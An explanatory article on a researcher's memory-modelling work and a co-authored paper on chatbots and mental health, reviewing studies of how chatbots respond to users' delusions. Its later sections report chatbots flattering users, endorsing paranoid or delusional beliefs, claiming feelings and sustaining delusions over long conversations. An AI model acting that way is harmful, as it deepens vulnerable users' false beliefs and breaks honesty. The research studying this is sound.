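The model also changes how stories end. In experiments by Petar Raykov and colleagues, people who watched a video that stopped too early often remembered more of the event than they had seen, and people who watched one that ran past its natural ending often forgot the extra part. Spens and Burgess tested the model on 100 stories that stopped early, 100 that ran on too long and 100 normal ones. One story broke off while a guitarist was auditioning for a band, and Mistral recalled that he got in. Another, about a lost dog, ended with an unrelated passage about peer pressure, which Mistral left out. Some of the added endings came from different stories, so they may have been easier to drop than the extra footage in the videos.

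### Inference from separate memories

For problem solving, Spens and Burgess again used GPT-2, in a version with 345 million parameters. It started with random weights, so it learned only from simulated replay. They also stored memories without compressing them.

In the spatial task, each environment was a three-by-three grid of places with random two-letter names. A walk might read "uq NORTH sx EAST tp SOUTH ec WEST", and the next place must be "uq", because the four moves form a loop. GPT-2 was trained on 20 walks in each of 100,000 grids. A second task replaced the places with members of a family and the moves with relationships such as "parent of".

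GPT-2 performed well on grids and families with names it had not seen in those arrangements, which it could not have done by memorising the training walks. It could also solve problems on larger grids. Inside the network, patterns of activity were similar for places close together in a grid and for places in the same position in different grids. A standard GPT-2 trained on ordinary text did not show these similarities. Spens and Burgess compare this with brain-imaging evidence that, as people consolidate tasks with the same structure, they develop a shared representation of them.

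They then split the necessary information between two memories. For example, "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef" and "ef WEST gh" together imply that "ab" is north of "gh". With both memories in its prompt, GPT-2 did better than without them, and better than a program that picked a name at random from the retrieved memories.

That random choice is a weak stand-in for what a hippocampus could do alone. Retrieval was also easy, because the program looked up walks from the right grid or family. The test shows that GPT-2 can combine relevant memories, but not that the model could find them among thousands of similar ones.

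### What a text-trained model can show about a brain

Mistral had already learned from a vast amount of text before it stored any stories. Simulations that use it therefore start with something like an adult's general knowledge, and can't show how replay would build that knowledge in the first place. The GPT-2 simulations start without prior knowledge, but they model only very small worlds.

In their discussion, Spens and Burgess argue that the brain has some kind of general-purpose network that learns by reducing its prediction errors on replayed sequences, and that it uses this network together with specific memories. They do not claim that language models mirror the brain. Even if both learn by prediction, their mechanisms may be very different. They describe the work as mainly a model of psychological data rather than neural data.

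This is a reasonable defence of the simulations of memory errors. The VAE learned from pictures and Mistral from text, yet both drifted towards the typical case, so the drift doesn't seem to depend on language. The defence supports the claim about the hippocampus and neocortex less well, because a different division of labour between them might produce the same errors.

Spens and Burgess offer some predictions that could distinguish their account from others, including two that they don't test in the paper. The first is that people should be most likely to forget moderately surprising details. The neocortex can fill in expected details and the hippocampus stores very surprising ones, but neither process helps with those in between. The second is that memories that fit existing schemas should depend more on the front of the hippocampus than on the back.

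### GENESIS

GENESIS, the rival model, also treats recall as RAG, but limits the capacity of two VAEs. The cortical VAE turns an experience into a compact code, which an episodic store keeps. The hippocampal VAE compresses that code further into a "key", a kind of index entry, and combines it with information about when the event happened. To recall something, the system finds the best matching key and retrieves the code stored with it, which the cortical VAE turns back into an experience.

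The GENESIS simulations use coloured handwritten digits rather than stories. When the cortical VAE has little capacity, the recalled digits look more alike, with each 7 closer to a typical 7. The keys also let GENESIS reproduce some effects of order, such as better immediate recall of the last items on a list. The 2026 model stores details in order, but Spens and Burgess didn't test it on these effects.

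The two models should give different results if the hippocampus has less capacity while a person is forming a memory. In GENESIS, the person would have more trouble finding the memory, but any memory they found would be as detailed as before. In Spens and Burgess's model, the hippocampus holds the surprising details, so the person would recall a more typical version of the event.

They also differ on old memories. GENESIS trains its cortical VAE in advance and doesn't simulate consolidation, so recalling a particular event always requires the episodic store. Losing the store should therefore impair recall of old and new events equally. Spens and Burgess predict that the neocortex could still produce an approximate version of an old event without the store. This difference may not last, since the GENESIS paper proposes adding consolidation through replay.

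### Choosing what to do during sleep

The 2026 model replays memories at random, stores a fixed number of details and follows preset rules about when to search the hippocampus. Spens and Burgess suggest that a controller could learn to make these choices. Spens and colleagues had already built such a controller for replay in *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning*.

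Their system alternates between "wake" and "sleep". When awake, it attempts a task and stores new experiences in a simple list that represents the hippocampus. During sleep, the controller chooses among several actions, which in the first two tasks are training on stored memories, using them to update a "world model" (a model of the environment), and training on new examples that the world model generates. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Its reward depends on how well the system does when it next wakes.

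In the first task, the system learns to name ten kinds of clothing from small pictures. It receives 200 pictures in each wake phase and takes three actions in each sleep phase. In one setting it sees all ten kinds every time, and in the other only two kinds at a time, although the test always covers all ten. The results are averages over 25 runs in each setting:

| Strategy | Accuracy, two kinds at a time | Accuracy, all ten kinds | Mean |
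| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.359 |
| Memory replay only | 0.171 | 0.411 | 0.291 |
| Generative replay only | 0.307 | 0.355 | 0.331 |

When all ten kinds of picture were available, the controller learned to replay real pictures, which are better than generated ones. When only two were available at a time, training on the latest pictures made the system forget the earlier kinds, so the controller learned to update the world model and then train on generated pictures of every kind seen so far. The controller matched the better fixed strategy in each setting but never beat it, so its higher mean comes from choosing the right strategy for each setting.

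The system also learns which memories are worth replaying. It estimates each picture's Shapley value, the average gain in accuracy from adding it to different sets of training pictures. Suppose accuracy is 0.10 with no pictures, 0.30 with picture A, 0.20 with picture B and 0.35 with both. Adding A gains 0.20 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its value is 0.175. A small model learns to predict these values, and the system picks valuable pictures that aren't too similar to each other. Compared with random selection, this raised accuracy from 0.307 to 0.438 for memory replay and from 0.290 to 0.373 for generated pictures. Typical pictures were the most useful early in learning, and unusual ones were the most useful later.

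The second task is a six-by-six maze in which one barrier appears and another disappears before each test. The system stores 50 journeys through the new maze, then has three actions to prepare for the test. The controller learned to update its world model and practise on simulated journeys. It reached the goal in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 16.1% for memory replay only. Replay did so much worse partly because 50 journeys are too few to train this kind of maze solver, while a world model can use them to generate many more. Choosing which journeys to simulate raised the 82.2% success rate to 87.1%.

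In the third task, the system sees 20 relationships from a family tree or a spatial grid and must infer the rest. The controller can choose from six actions, including doing nothing, and sleep may end at any moment. In the spatial version, it learned to first save the relationships it had seen, which guaranteed some reward. It then moved them into a knowledge graph, trained the world model and used it to infer new relationships. For example, if X is west of Y and Y is west of Z, then X is west of Z. The family version showed a similar pattern.

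Nalluru and colleagues also argue that the brain generates its own training data during rest, and predict that the hippocampus will produce prediction-error signals at those times, even with no sensory input. The controller adds the hypothesis that the brain should use generated experience when recent memories are too few, or cover too little of what the animal needs to know. Spens and colleagues intend the controller as a basis for predictions about replay, and don't compare its choices with recordings from animals or people.

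They also warn against drawing general conclusions yet about which memories are best to replay, because many settings affect the estimated values and they haven't tested how much the results depend on those settings. Estimating the values takes a lot of computation. In the clothing task, it also requires a separate set of labelled pictures to measure improvement, which a brain may not have. The maze version doesn't need such a set because it uses the world model to estimate how much each journey would help.

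## The 2025–2026 paper on chatbots and mental health

Outside memory research, Spens co-wrote *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on how chatbots affect what people believe. It appeared as a preprint on 25 July 2025 (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) and, after peer review, in *Nature Mental Health* on 10 March 2026 (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026). The paper's central idea is bidirectional belief amplification, a feedback loop in which user and chatbot each strengthen the belief the other expresses.

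Psychiatrists have used the term "folie à deux" (French for "madness of two") for a delusion that two closely connected people share. A delusion is, roughly, a belief that doesn't change when the evidence goes against it. In the technological version, a chatbot takes the place of one of the two people.

The subtitle changed from "mental illness" in the preprint to "mental health" in the published version. The authors don't explain the change, but the published version gives more space to emotional attachment to chatbots, which need not involve illness. The 2026 abstract is also more cautious, stating that people with mental health conditions may face increased risks from chatbots, whereas the 2025 abstract stated that they do.

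### The authors and Spens's part

Spens is the third of the paper's nine authors. The first, Sebastian Dohnány, and the last, Matthew Nour, both have posts in Oxford's Department of Psychiatry. Nour submitted the preprint, is the corresponding author and hosts the code for its simulation. The clinical observations come from Nour and Alastair Reid, who work in UK mental health clinics. They report that some patients with emerging psychosis (a loss of contact with shared reality) or mania had been using chatbots in ways that resembled cases described in the media.

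There is no public account of what Spens contributed. The final preprint does not list each author's contribution, and Spens's web page did not list the paper in June 2026. Searches found no post or interview in which Spens describes how the collaboration began. The paper briefly explains retrieval-augmented generation, which is central to Spens and Burgess's 2026 memory model, but this doesn't show who wrote that passage.

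Three authors declare jobs at companies that make chatbots: Nour at Microsoft AI, and Murray Shanahan and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. The first version of the preprint listed only the DeepMind jobs. The declarations list nothing for Spens.

### How the loop could work

The argument starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. For example, a user might ask whether colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose. The chatbot could agree that it sounds deliberate, or it could suggest some innocent explanations. If raters tend to prefer the first answer, training will make the chatbot more likely to agree with users in other conversations too. This tendency to agree with and validate what users say is called sycophancy.

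Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, because people favour information that fits what they already believe or makes them feel better. Ratings also measure how an answer feels at the time rather than whether it helps a month later. Dohnány and colleagues call this gap between the measure and the real goal "proxy failure". They cite a 2025 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate false beliefs.

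Users may add to the problem by returning to chatbots that agree with them. They also tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, and so treat agreement as evidence. Suppose someone gives a suspicion a 5% chance of being true, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, so five replies raise the probability from 5% to about 63%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, its replies are not evidence and the probability should have stayed at 5%.

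*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models such conversations and concludes that sycophancy can make even an ideally rational user highly confident in an outlandish belief. If that is right, the loop doesn't require the human biases that Dohnány, Nour and their co-authors emphasise, though those biases would probably strengthen it.

A chatbot's language model receives the whole conversation so far on every turn, so a suspicion in the user's first message influences the first reply, and both influence everything that follows. Some chatbots also store information about the user, which could carry a belief from one conversation into the next.

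Isolation then reduces outside correction, because someone who talks mostly to a chatbot has fewer chances to check an idea with other people. A friend might disagree or get tired of the subject, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. The paper calls the result a "single-person echo chamber".

Dohnány and colleagues also suggest that people are less sceptical of a chatbot they see as a friend, though they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. In a general-knowledge task run by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, the intelligence people attributed to a chatbot predicted changes in their beliefs better than the consciousness they attributed to it.

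### People at risk and proposed safeguards

The authors expect the loop to affect many people slightly and a few people severely. They think people with psychosis are at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. People with social anxiety or insecure attachment may prefer a companion that can't reject them. People with autistic traits may be more likely to see a chatbot as human-like, or to use it instead of having difficult conversations with people. People with psychiatric conditions are also often lonely, which can lead them to use chatbots more. The authors infer most of this from what researchers already knew about these groups, not from measurements of how chatbots affect them.

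Existing safeguards may miss the problem because it develops slowly. Companies often test chatbots in short conversations, but real conversations can go on for days. Content filters are designed to detect overt danger, such as talk of suicide, and a belief that strengthens a little with each reply may never trigger them. Unusual language, such as the disordered speech of some people with psychosis or mania, may also be rare in the training data, which makes a chatbot's replies harder to predict.

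The paper offers seven sets of questions for clinicians to ask patients. They cover how often the patient uses chatbots, whether they have customised one, what kind of relationship they have with it, and whether they discuss symptoms with it. The rest cover whether the chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, whether it has influenced major decisions, and whether the patient could live without it. Clinicians could also teach patients to think of a chatbot as playing a role.

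The proposals for developers include testing chatbots on simulated patients, measuring how sycophantic chatbots are and how much they encourage attachment, and strengthening safeguards when a user shows signs of vulnerability. The last would require software that monitors conversations for such signs. The authors want this monitoring to preserve privacy, but it could still label people wrongly.

Medical-device rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because companies don't market them as medical products. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central system for reporting harm, modelled on the UK's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. They also want companies to share safety data with regulators and researchers, and think that chatbots marketed as medical devices should meet the same standards of care as human clinicians.

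### The simulation

To illustrate the loop, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other, one as a user and the other as a chatbot. The five user personas varied in how paranoid they were about their workplace, and the six chatbot personas ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. Each of the 30 pairings had ten 10-turn conversations, for a total of 300. Every conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately not invited them to lunch. Another copy of GPT-4o mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

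The authors then tested whether each side's rating predicted the other's next one. For the user, the calculation has roughly this form:

$$U_t = 0.374\,C_{t-1} + b\,U_{\text{prev}} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $U_t$ is the rating of the user's message, $C_{t-1}$ is the rating of the chatbot message just before it, and $U_{\text{prev}}$ is the rating of the user's earlier message. The other terms control for the pairing and for how far the conversation has gone. In the opposite direction, from user to chatbot, the coefficient was 0.450. Both results were statistically significant ($p<0.001$). The 2025 preprint reported the same pattern with different coefficients, 0.365 and 0.524.

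If the coefficients are in rating points, a chatbot message rated one point higher for paranoia predicts a user reply rated about 0.37 points higher, for users with the same earlier rating. A user message rated one point higher predicts a chatbot reply rated 0.45 points higher. A one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia would therefore raise its own later rating, through the user, by only about 0.17 points (0.37 × 0.45). The coefficients show that each side follows the other, but not that paranoia keeps rising, which also depends on how much of each side's earlier paranoia persists. The authors measured escalation separately, as the difference between the first and last ratings.

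Some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would start doing so. The simulated users are a bigger problem. GPT-4o mini played both the users and the chatbots, and it may be agreeable in either role, so a simulated user might give way where a person would not. The model also rated the messages, and could have the same blind spots in every role. The simulation ends after the tenth turn, so it can't show whether the user's belief would last until the next day or survive a talk with a friend.

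The authors acknowledge that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking. They conclude only that the chatbot tended to adapt to the user's paranoia in potentially unhelpful ways.

### Is "folie à deux" the right comparison?

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, May 2026) criticised the comparison. Nielsen and Osler write that in the classical cases, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who does not have psychosis, so treating the chatbot as the source attributes psychosis to a machine. They also argue that the user's condition may be more serious than that of the second person in the classical cases, and conclude that the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate". They add that folie à deux is no longer a separate diagnosis in the latest editions of the two main diagnostic manuals.

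The 2026 paper partly anticipates this criticism. It makes "no strong claims about chatbot sentience or internal representation", and uses "belief" and "delusion" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs. It also says that the loop resembles a folie à deux only "in the extreme". These qualifications answer the charge of attributing psychosis to a machine, but the name is still misleading about who starts the process, because the user raises the suspicion first in the simulation. The claim that each side reinforces the other could still be true.

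Nielsen and Osler also doubt that "AI psychosis", the popular label for such cases, is a new disorder. People had delusions about machines long before chatbots, including a patient in 1810 who believed that an "air loom" was influencing him. People who are already becoming ill may also seek out long conversations with a chatbot. And if chatbots could cause psychosis in otherwise healthy people, clinicians might expect to see far more cases, because so many people now use them. This is a good argument against a large effect on the general population, but a weaker one against a rare effect on vulnerable people, the group the 2026 paper expects to be at greatest risk.

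Nielsen and Osler agree that the concern about sycophancy is justified, but think a focus on false beliefs is too narrow. A user might gradually lose a sense of the world as shared with other people without adopting any clear delusion. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift".

Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative. They don't know how common belief amplification is, either among people with mental health conditions or in general.

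### Scripted tests of chatbots

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) builds on the preprint and tests how chatbots respond as a user becomes more delusional. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, with themes such as a romance with the chatbot or a special mission. In half of them the user states the delusion and any harmful plan openly, and in the rest the user hides them behind requests that sound harmless. They ran every scenario on eight models, 1,536 turns in total, and used GPT-4o mini to score the replies.

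The models' average score was 0.91 on a scale where 0 means challenging the delusion, 1 means carrying on without confirming or denying it, and 2 means endorsing it. They suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the turns where the researchers looked for it, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. They also did worse when the user was indirect, which supports the concern that safeguards screen for overt danger.

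The models differed widely in how much they confirmed delusions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. This suggests that training on human ratings doesn't inevitably produce this kind of sycophancy. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current chatbots.

The test covers only how the chatbot responds to the user. The user's messages follow a script and become more delusional whatever the chatbot replies, so its replies can't calm the user or make things worse.

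### Conversations with real users

The best evidence on both halves comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people whose chatbot use had ended badly, using a language model to label the messages and checking a sample by hand. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them.

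In total, 15.5% of users' messages were labelled delusional, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were labelled sycophantic. The chatbots implied that they had feelings or were conscious in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who talk for a long time are more likely to become attached.

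These percentages describe the conversations but don't show who influenced whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using almost the same set of messages. They set out to test the two-way account against the possibility that chatbots merely echo users. Spens and her eight co-authors were not involved in that study.

In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which then fades. If $p$ is the probability that the user's next message is delusional, then

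$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{C}\,z_{C} + \beta_{U}\,z_{U}$$

The totals $z_C$ and $z_U$ come from the chatbot's and the user's earlier delusional messages, $\beta_C$ and $\beta_U$ are the strengths of their effects, and $\alpha$ sets the starting level. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A second equation models the chatbot's messages in the same way. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit much worse ($\chi^2 = 2988$, $p<0.001$), as expected if influence runs both ways. With so many messages, though, even a modest influence would produce a very large statistic.

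Mehta and colleagues estimated four kinds of influence. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half of a message's influence to fade, counting only the turns of the side it affects. The last column is the average influence that had built up, in log-odds:

| Influence | Strength | Half-life | Average influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
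| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly, but the effect fades quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first and lasts longer. On average, the largest influence is from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. In the model, a chatbot message to a typical participant has about a 7% chance of being delusional when no influence from earlier messages remains. Adding 1.09 to the log-odds raises this to about 19%.

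Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to stay consistent with what it has written. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one. This tendency fits the argument's claim that each reply becomes part of the conversation's context, but it makes agreement with the user seem less central.

The study is observational, so "influence" means only that one side's messages help predict what the other side writes later, beyond what the other side's own earlier messages predict. This doesn't show causation, partly because the labels record whether a message is delusional but not how strongly. If a user's delusion is getting worse, the chatbot's reply may reflect that better than the label on the user's message does, and so predict the user's next message without having caused it. The labels are also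 imperfect, since human raters would have disagreed with about a third of the software's "delusional" labels on user messages.

All 19 participants had experienced delusions and chose to share their conversations. Where the model is known, most of the messages came from GPT-4o. The results therefore can't show how common such loops are, or whether they occur as often with newer chatbots. Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to run an experiment that encourages delusions. Randomly giving some users a less agreeable chatbot would be easier to defend ethically, and could test whether the chatbot's replies change what people believe.
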